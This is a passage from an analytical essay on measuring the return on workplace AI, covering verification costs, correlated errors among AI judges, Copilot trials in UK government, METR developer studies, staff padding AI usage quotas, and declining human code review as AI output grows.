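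He tried to put numbers on his model by asking four AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a shared disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. In some of their scenarios, that chance was 68% or 83%. These are AI models' guesses about how far people can trust AI, so they are weak evidence.

Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost to verify probably overstates the cost of checking work whose errors take a long time to appear. It treats this checking as expensive because the checker remains answerable throughout. But someone who has the agreed terms can spot a wrong renewal date in a minute, even though the error may take two years to cause any damage. The delay does give the firm less reason to check.

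According to the paper, the first AI systems to spread widely were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can check the output in seconds. If that is right, early adoption was mostly in the safe industrial zone. This is fairly reassuring, because the worry about hidden harm would lead us to expect the opposite.

They give no data to support this, though, and "in seconds" understates how long some of these uses take to check. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's article about the paper, lists summarising text among the things people can check quickly. A reader can see within seconds that a summary is well written, but finding out whether it is accurate means reading the original. Murray also describes companies that now produce more code than their staff can realistically review, and says that the code often ships anyway.

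Some difficult work has become very easy to check. Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for cases where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how the AI reached it, and mathematical proofs are their clearest example. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its language, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Their other example, predicting how proteins fold, is less convincing because confirming a predicted shape can take months of laboratory work.

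An ordinary office can do something similar when it can check its work against a reliable record, such as a bank statement for a set of accounts. If software could check the contracts for less than $20 each, the firm would use it without outside pressure. But no program can prove that a contract is what the client needed.

### Using AI to check AI

When work has no mechanical test, a firm can cut the cost of checking by having another AI do it. Suppose an AI checker costs $1 a contract and catches half of the harmful mistakes. The firm's cost per contract falls from $21 to $12 and society's from $81 to $42, so the firm and its clients both gain.

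A firm that bears half of the losses was already paying a person to check everything, at a total of $31 a contract. With the AI checker it pays $22, so it switches, and society's cost rises from $31 to $42. If the firm wrongly believes that the AI checker catches 90% of mistakes, it will switch even if it bears every loss itself, because it expects to pay $10 a contract when the true cost is $42.

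Catalini and colleagues are especially worried about this false confidence. They argue that when the AI doing the work and the AI checking it share blind spots, more tasks will appear verified while real quality falls.

AI models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models judging other models' work. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten judges therefore gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

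*When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge also tend to make mistakes in the same cases, although disagreement among the human raters may account for some of the overlap.

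A second checker is less useful when it shares errors with the first, but it still helps. If two checkers each miss half of the mistakes and their misses are unrelated, 25% of mistakes get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.21, about 30% do. That loss is fairly small, whereas Catalini and colleagues simply assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large.

Their worry may be more justified when one AI checks another's work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models, drawn from 15 openly available ones, judge the same fixed claims, and both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false ones. Errors may overlap more in an office, where one model judges text that another has written.

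How well an AI checker works also depends on what it can see. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that using a checker costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one didn't make up for a missing source document. An AI checker that sees only the finished contract can't verify that the renewal date is the one the two sides agreed on, however capable it is.

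## How far wrong can a before-and-after comparison be?

Even the benefits that a firm records can be wrong, because a number that rose after an AI tool arrived may have risen for other reasons. Suppose an insurance team settled 100 claims a day in March, got an AI tool in April and settled 130 a day by September. A before-and-after comparison credits the tool with all 30 extra claims. But if a similar team without the tool went from 100 to 115 over the same months, the tool probably accounts for only 15 of them:

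estimated effect = (130 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 15

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If one extra claim a day is worth $1,000 a year and the tool costs $10,000 a year, the correction cuts the return on investment from 200% to 50%. At one software firm, a correction of this size reduced a raw doubling to about 1.5 times.

### What pushes the number up or down

Changes unrelated to the tool can bias the result in either direction. The claims team may already have been getting faster, or a storm may have brought in more claims. A firm that buys a tool after its worst quarter in years will probably see an improvement whatever it bought, because a more ordinary quarter usually follows an unusually bad one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and here it makes the tool look more effective than it is.

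Comparing people who volunteer for an AI tool with those who don't can understate the tool's benefit, even though enthusiasts may try harder to make it work. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, found this in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It gave licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, to 3,549 office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by a colleague. The analysts then surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences about eight routine tasks. The raw gap between the groups was 10 minutes a day in Copilot's favour. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar characteristics barely changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes. The analysts think that people keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hid part of the saving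 in the raw comparison.

This is plausible, but the analysts measured interest in AI several months into the trial, when using Copilot may already have increased it. Adjusting for something the tool changed can distort the estimate. The 19 minutes also appears to be an average of eight estimates, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Together they would add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them over an hour.

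Novelty usually makes early results look too good. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom got Copilot. Weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and settled at around 37% in the final two months. A firm that measured the saving in the first weeks and multiplied it up to a year would have included a good deal of use driven by curiosity. A firm can also underestimate the saving if staff spend those weeks learning to use the tool.

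Managers like to run pilots where they expect success, which makes the results too optimistic for everyone else. The welfare department's trial left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres. The firms that Dillon and colleagues studied all wanted to be early adopters, and even among them average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

A short evaluation misses effects that appear after it ends. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) that used Cursor, an AI code editor. It found that work was faster in the short term, but the code was more complex in the long term, which makes it harder to change. An evaluation that stopped early would record only the faster work. Stopping early usually makes a tool look better than it is, although some benefits are also slow to appear.

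Many evaluations ask people how much time they save, and the answers seem to be too high more often than too low. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave many more neutral and negative results. The comparison is loose because the studies used 187 different indicators of productivity or something related to it. People sometimes guess too low, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes earlier research on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot where this happened. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for an estimate of time saved. In a survey of 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less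 than an hour.

### What developers believed and what happened

The best-known test of such guesses comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

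Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A firm that relied on their estimates would have reported a gain while losing time and paying for the licence.

The experiment also relied on self-reports, because the developers reported how long they spent on each task. But people can track the hours they work. It is much harder to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, which people have to do to answer a questionnaire about time saved.

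The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were state of the art in the first half of 2025 but are far weaker than today's models. The developers also knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left AI less to add than in a pilot placed where success is likely. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

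METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026). The 10 developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out that AI saved no time.

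METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 4% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If she submits only the six, the measured saving will be 4%, but the saving across all her work would be about 22%.

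One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. Developers may also have withheld tasks from the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

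METR is probably right about the direction of the error. The size of the error is much less certain, because the argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and their forecasts in the first experiment were poor. METR calls its data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown.

A survey METR (2026) published in May shows why even accurate figures for time saved can mislead. The 349 technical workers surveyed reported working a median of three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians fell between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them quick, such as displaying a researcher's data in an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Multiplying hours saved by a wage would value the dashboard at what it would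 have cost to build by hand.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and reality, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is weak evidence about typical workers.

### Two evaluations of one Copilot trial

Twelve British public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. The government called the methodology "robust" in a written statement (UK Parliament, 2025).

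The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial, which 7,115 users answered. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts took the middle of each band, counting the top one as 60 minutes. The survey had no option for losing time, so a user who lost ten minutes a day checking Copilot's mistakes could only tick the lowest band. Such answers inflate the average, while counting the top band as 60 minutes lowers it if some people saved far more than an hour. The trial had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service states that the savings are self-reported and that readers need other research to judge what they are worth.

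One of the twelve bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, also published its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It covers 1,000 licences, of which about 70% went to volunteers and 30% to a random sample of staff. The analysts asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of these diaries.

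The diaries recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. For each one, staff gave the time the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. They also said whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without a licence. If they had not used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

| Task | Average hours saved, as first reported | After counting unused output and extra tasks |
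|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Adjusting for the answers to two extra questions cut the estimated saving from brainstorming by three-quarters and turned the estimated saving from images into a loss. The adjustment may go too far because it treats every extra task as worthless, when some probably had value.

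The analysts also timed 11 people on set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users wrote better summaries of reports, and took under 13 minutes against nearly 42 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although the diaries had shown a time saving on that task. With only two or three people in each group, these results are weak evidence.

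The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on this because measuring productivity wasn't a main aim. In interviews, six staff without licences said they had not noticed their colleagues becoming more productive.

The two reports are compatible, since someone can save 26 minutes a day and spend them on a lunchtime walk, as some of the department's interviewees did. The department also warns that its findings aren't comparable with those of other bodies in the trial, because their methods and aims differed. It had no measurements from before the pilot and no long-term data. The gap between the reports therefore comes largely from the different questions used for each, and the survey with fewer questions produced the figure that is easier to use in an ROI calculation.

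### What better designs repair

The most reliable way to separate a tool's effect from everything else is to assign access at random. Both groups then experience the same months and contain similar shares of enthusiasts, so trends and volunteering affect them about equally. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) tells British officials to explore an experiment first and rule it out only if it isn't feasible or appropriate. Assigning a tool at random sacrifices little when it is in short supply. The firms in the study by Dillon and colleagues could buy at most 300 licences each, so most of their staff would have gone without anyway.

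Dillon and colleagues found that workers who got a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't. The estimate was 3.6 hours for people who became regular users because they got a licence, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The larger figure is the average effect divided by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, which is a little over a third based on these two estimates. This calculation assumes that licences saved no email time for anybody else. A firm deciding whether to buy 300 licences should use the 1.3 hours, because it pays for every licence, whether or not people use it regularly.

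Randomising within the 66 firms could not make them typical of other firms, so the problem of where pilots take place remained. Laboratory experiments have a similar weakness. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that they isolate causes well, but that field experiments better show how people behave in ordinary work.

If everyone is going to get the tool eventually, a firm can give it to offices in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. The order has to be random, or the keenest offices will go first. The analysis can also go wrong if it compares offices that have just received the tool with offices that already had it. Suppose a tool lets an office handle 10 more cases a day in its first quarter and 20 more in its second. Office A gets it in January and office B in April. From the first quarter to the second, both offices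 improve by 10 cases a day, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison group for B will conclude that the tool did nothing for B. Dillon and colleagues avoided this by comparing workers only with others at the same firm who had joined the experiment at the same time.

A staggered rollout loses its comparison group once the last office gets the tool. A firm can keep one by leaving a small random holdout group without the tool for a year or more, so it can see whether early gains fade and whether costs appear later. Keeping people in this group is difficult, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. In the study by Dillon and colleagues, some workers in the comparison group got Copilot licences anyway, and any of them could use ChatGPT.

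Randomly assigning access to a tool can also hide costs that fall on colleagues. If people with the tool send muddled meeting summaries to the comparison group, that group loses time and the tool looks better than it is. Randomising whole teams would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't capture costs that fall on customers.

None of these designs helps if the outcome measured is too narrow. Dillon and colleagues worked from software logs and could not see what anyone wrote, so they can't tell whether people handled email more efficiently or read it less carefully. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier field experiments for counting lines of code or submitted changes, because AI can raise both without getting more done, by making code longer or leading people to split the same work into more pieces. In the business department's timed tasks, Copilot users made slides 42% faster, but their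 average accuracy score was 1.5 out of 5, against a perfect 5 for people who didn't use it.

Measuring quality takes extra work, as it did in the Chinese factories, where researchers had to hire inspectors to find the extra defects. Suppose the firm that draws up contracts for its clients chose at random which ones its staff would write and which ones an AI would write unchecked. After a month it would correctly find that the AI's contracts were far cheaper, but it would not find any mistakes in them unless somebody read them.

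## What happens when AI use or output becomes a target?

A good comparison group can help an organisation interpret a number, but it helps much less once managers order staff to raise that number, because staff may then game it. Companies have set such targets both for how much their staff use AI and for how much they produce with it.

### Tokenmaxxing

Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes, each about three quarters of a word. Early in 2026, many technology companies began treating heavy token use as the mark of a good employee, which people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing". *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. Huang thought something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

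Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told staff token use played no part in performance reviews, but some believed managers watched it anyway.

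Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that by June Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards and Uber had capped each employee's AI spending at $1,500 a month. Companies corrected the mistake fairly quickly because token costs appear on an invoice. They would probably have been slower to notice wasted staff time.

These news reports show that some people inflated their numbers, but not how many did.

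### Two hundred questions a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could measure the gaming because they had the text of every question staff asked. They studied a large, unnamed medical-device company in China. On 1 March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 by manual search, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month.

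At the end of March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order did get people to try the assistant. By the end of April 46% of staff had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. About 2,200 people started using it in three months. The order reached every branch at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and some people would have tried the assistant eventually. But first-time use had been low before the order, and the number of people who had tried the assistant tripled within a month of it. Despite the fines, two in five staff had still not asked a single question by the end of June.

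Many of those who did use the assistant were filling a quota. Among staff who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. They also left many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few for 7% or 8%.

Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly copied an earlier one by the same person that month. They used an AI model to identify personal or off-task queries, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. Together, repeated and off-task queries made up 31% of the total.

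The true share of padding could be lower, since someone who repeats a question may want a better answer. But it seems more likely to be higher, because a salesperson who asks about a product she knows by heart, just to reach 200 queries, has still submitted a new, work-related one. The researchers don't know whether anyone used the answers.

Repeated and off-task queries can inflate any return that a firm calculates from usage. If the company had valued each query at five minutes saved, it would have credited each person who met the target with saving nearly 17 hours a month. About five of those hours would have come from repeated or off-task queries, which probably wasted time.

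Three months into the scheme, branches passed on complaints that 200 queries took too long, and headquarters cut the target to 100. Nobody at headquarters had looked at what staff were asking. The company announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and 8 more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old target. This accidentally gave the researchers a staggered rollout, with the branches still on the old target as the comparison group.

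The branches didn't switch at random, and those that act promptly on a memo may be better run in other ways. But before the change, the branches that switched looked similar to the others, and their usage and sales had followed similar paths.

After the switch, the average employee submitted 29 fewer queries a month, a fall of 30%. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 26 of the 29, or 90%. Work-related queries that weren't repeats fell by about three. That drop could easily be chance, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 7, so a larger drop is also possible. Queries that the AI model rated as most closely tied to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. A manager who saw only total use would have concluded that adoption was failing.

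Even staff who had tried the assistant before it was required, and so presumably had some interest in it, padded their query counts. When the target fell, they submitted about 38 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. Their other work-related queries also fell by about 15, which may mean that some of those had been padding too or that the higher target had sustained some useful habits.

The company recorded individual results only for sales staff. Among more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, monthly sales rose 7% when the target fell, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 15%. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch.

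Time savings alone seem unlikely to explain how much the smaller quota raised sales. Gong and colleagues also estimated how each salesperson's sales varied from month to month with the number of repeated or off-task queries. By that estimate, the fall in such queries would be associated with only about 0.7% more sales, a tenth of the measured rise. Staff may have gained more from avoiding the end-of-month rush or from using the assistant better. The smaller quota's true effect may also be near the bottom of the interval.

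Gong and colleagues don't conclude that firms should avoid targets, and they can't say which target would have been best. If the purpose of a quota is to get people past their first attempt, a small one that lasts a couple of months might work as well as a large permanent one. Their data slightly support this, because first-time use rose briefly when branches switched to the lower target.

### Doubling the number of code changes

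A target for output seems harder to game than a target for use, since somebody has to produce something. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's shared code.

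The company had already bought commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on spending, so this was close to a best case. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used the AI tools and when. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By a simple before-and-after comparison, the company had met its target two months early.

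To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing developers from the month they started using AI with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. At the level of use in April 2026, the adjusted gain was 1.46 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once. Some of it may still be due to AI, since better models or automated reviewers could have helped the whole company. He and colleagues therefore put the effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

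The gain could also be smaller. Two stricter methods, which never compare new adopters with people who had already adopted AI, put the average gain from adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither clearly rules out zero. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because the gain grows with use and few developers without AI remained for comparison by 2026. Their reasoning is reasonable, but the estimated gain still depends a good deal on the method.

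Gains also varied widely around the average. Developers in the top quarter for AI use produced about three times as many changes as before, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of being productive, so this doesn't show that light users would triple their output by using AI more. The gain was about 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, and 12% in older ones, which could be chance.

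Even the cautious figures imply a large return. Suppose an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, and each extra change is worth what earlier changes cost to produce. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, so the raw increase would give a return on investment of about 1,800%, and the adjusted increase about 700%. Hidden costs would have to exceed roughly $6,000 per developer per month to cancel the adjusted gain. The assumed value of an extra change is the weak point in this calculation.

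### Did the developers game the target?

He and colleagues looked for four signs that developers had met the target without doing more work.

| If developers were gaming the target | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Output would jump for everyone soon after the email | It rose by about 10% after the email, and the larger gains came as each developer started using AI and used it more |
| Changes would get smaller, because people would split their work | The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22% |
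| The extra changes would be mostly routine upkeep | With AI, new features rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all changes |
| People would simply work longer | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain |

These checks are much better than most companies would make, and they found little gaming of the familiar kind. AI may have made another kind easier. A developer could ask an AI to write a feature that no customer wants, and the result would be long, look like real work and need no overtime. Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating company Moody's told O'Brien, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI". He and colleagues accept that none of their checks measure what the added code accomplishes.

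The rise in bug fixes could also be a bad sign, because a developer who merges a faulty change and then its repair adds two merged changes to the count, while one who gets it right the first time adds one. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same collection of code. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers couldn't link a fix to the change that had caused the fault.

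### What happened to review

Before programmers merge a change, a colleague usually reviews it. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one comment from a person, fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes was growing so fast, the shares alone understate the increase in changes that got little or no review. If the shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, they give roughly these numbers for every 100 changes in early 2025.

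| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes in total than before, but the number of changes that no person had looked at rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

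Careful review also stayed slow. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of changes with written comments took more than about 63 hours to get from the first edit to the shared code. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more changes skipped careful review.

None of this lowers a count of merged changes, and it may raise the count, because less review means faster merging. A company that wants to keep human review has to plan for it separately.

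Other developers describe a similar shift. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Of those surveyed, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and the balance of their work moved towards checking. Vella and Blincoe call directing, judging and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". The engineers thought they were more productive, but many reported more mental strain and trouble concentrating. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks, so other engineers may feel differently.

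Less human review may do little harm. Half of the changes in early 2025 had received only a silent approval, which may have been little more than a click. AI reviewers can also be good at finding faults. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes an AI system that found all twelve previously unknown security flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in January 2026. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and researchers have only begun to test how well automated reviewers do in ordinary work.

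It is also unclear whether the target caused the change in review. The target applied to every developer at once, and the switch to automated review happened at about the same time. A company that bought the same tools without setting a target might have run short of reviewers just as quickly.

### Is AI-written code worse?

If weaker review had let through many obvious mistakes, the company should have seen more reverts, which undo earlier changes. But reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, and developers' own share of reverts didn't rise after they started using AI. Reverts per developer did increase, but more slowly than the number of changes.

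This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues read it, but much weaker evidence that quality held up. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, so unnoticed errors don't appear in the figures. Reverts are also a poor measure of maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can change the code later. Code can work for two years and then take a month to alter because nobody understands it. He and colleagues say that their measures can miss defects, failures that affect users, and maintainability problems.

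Their research group had already found a problem of this kind in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, whose code became more complex in the long term. That study measured complexity directly and the company study did not, so the two results are compatible. Few open-source projects have a manager who counts merged changes, so the added complexity probably came from how people used AI, not from a target.

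By contrast, *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2026), a controlled experiment, found no maintainability penalty when programmers continued developing code that others had written with AI help. But a company's code builds up through many thousands of changes over years, which an experiment can hardly reproduce. AI-written code may be fine in small amounts and still cause trouble when there is a lot of it that nobody has read.

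The most alarming figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. The report covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Code changes merged per developer | +16% |
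| Average size of a change | +51% |
| Bugs per change | +29% |
| Failures in live systems per month | +58% |
| Failures in live systems per change | +243% |
| Median time in review | +441% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31% |

The Faros report has no comparison group, and because AI use has mostly grown over time, the quarters with the highest use will usually be the most recent. The analysts also published only results that had a statistically significant link with AI use, so the report leaves out anything that AI didn't change.

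Some of the figures are less bad than they look. The size of changes grew by 51% while bugs per change grew by only 29%, so the number of bugs per line of code may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it has not yet adjusted for the size of changes. Bugs per line is the better measure of whether AI writes worse code than people, but each bug still affects customers regardless of how much code surrounds it.

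The largest figure for failures, a 243% rise in failures per change, is also hard to reconcile with the others. If failures per month rose by 58% and each developer merged 16% more changes, a team of constant size would have only about 36% more failures per change. Faros may have measured these numbers on different teams, or a few teams that started with almost no failures may have pushed up the average.

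Michels and colleagues rate the Faros report as medium-quality evidence because it comes from a vendor. They note that three other companies, CodeRabbit, GitClear and Veracode, have also published data showing problems in AI-written code. CodeRabbit examined 470 changes to open-source software and found 10.83 issues per change when AI had helped to write it, against 6.45 otherwise. It had to infer which changes involved AI from notes that developers had attached. Michels and colleagues treat the agreement among the four vendors as informative, but all four sell products that customers need more if AI-written code is bad, so their agreement is less persuasive than it would be if their interests differed.

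Amazon's experience shows how hard it is to trace a failure to AI, even inside one company. Its shopping site had two serious failures in March 2026, one of which lost about 120,000 orders. According to Michels and colleagues, an internal document mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as part of a recent trend of incidents, while the company publicly blamed misconfigured access controls. Amazon then introduced a 90-day rule requiring two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems.

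The studies' results may differ partly because they looked at different kinds of code. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on old code, where much of what a programmer needs to know isn't written down. The software company's results fit this, since its gain was mostly in newer code. But that code also used more modern technology, and no study has yet set out to test the idea.

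It is now fairly well settled that AI increases the amount of code developers merge in companies that use it heavily, and that human reviewers struggle to keep up. He and colleagues found both in a carefully designed study and have no obvious commercial interest, and the Faros data show the same. Nobody has settled whether AI writes worse code than people do, or what the additional code is worth. The company data end in April 2026 and the Faros data in March, and the models now available are stronger. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they also produce more code for the same number of reviewers.

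There is even less evidence on whether output targets themselves harm quality. At the medical-device company, staff in some branches had a lower target than others in the same month, so the researchers could see the effect of the higher target. The software company gave every engineer the same target, and no study has compared it with a similar company that adopted the same tools but let its developers decide how much to produce.

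## Which costs arrive late or fall on colleagues?

At the software company, each reviewer's workload roughly doubled, but a count of merged changes showed only a gain. A team that calculates its own return on AI usually leaves out the work it passes to colleagues and any harms that appear after the calculation, such as lost skills or a shortage of experienced staff.

### Work passed to colleagues

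In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what it means, correct it or start again.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports the results of an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident. Respondents thought that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop. The estimated cost, based on the salaries people reported, is $186 a month for each affected employee. At these rates, a firm of 10,000 would have 4,000 affected employees and lose about $9 million a year.

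These survey findings depend on recipients' memory and judgement. Recipients can't always tell whether a colleague used AI, and they may blame AI for a bad report that a person wrote. People also wrote muddled reports before AI, and the researchers have no earlier survey to compare these results with.

The figures don't fit together well either. At $40 an hour, $186 a month pays for about 4.7 hours, enough for two or three incidents. If those incidents were 15.4% of the work each person received, that person would receive only about 16 pieces of work a month, far too few for a desk job. Respondents may have been thinking of their worst cases when they estimated the time.

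The net cost is also much smaller than the headline $9 million. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes Liebscher, a workslop researcher, who estimates that each incident takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. That reduces the cost to about $1.6 million. If the sender saved half an hour, the firm still gained 10 minutes, though the sender's team would report a gain of 30. If the same document went to three people, the firm lost half an hour. The 20 minutes is also a guess about what would have happened without AI, and the developers in METR's first experiment were bad at making such guesses.

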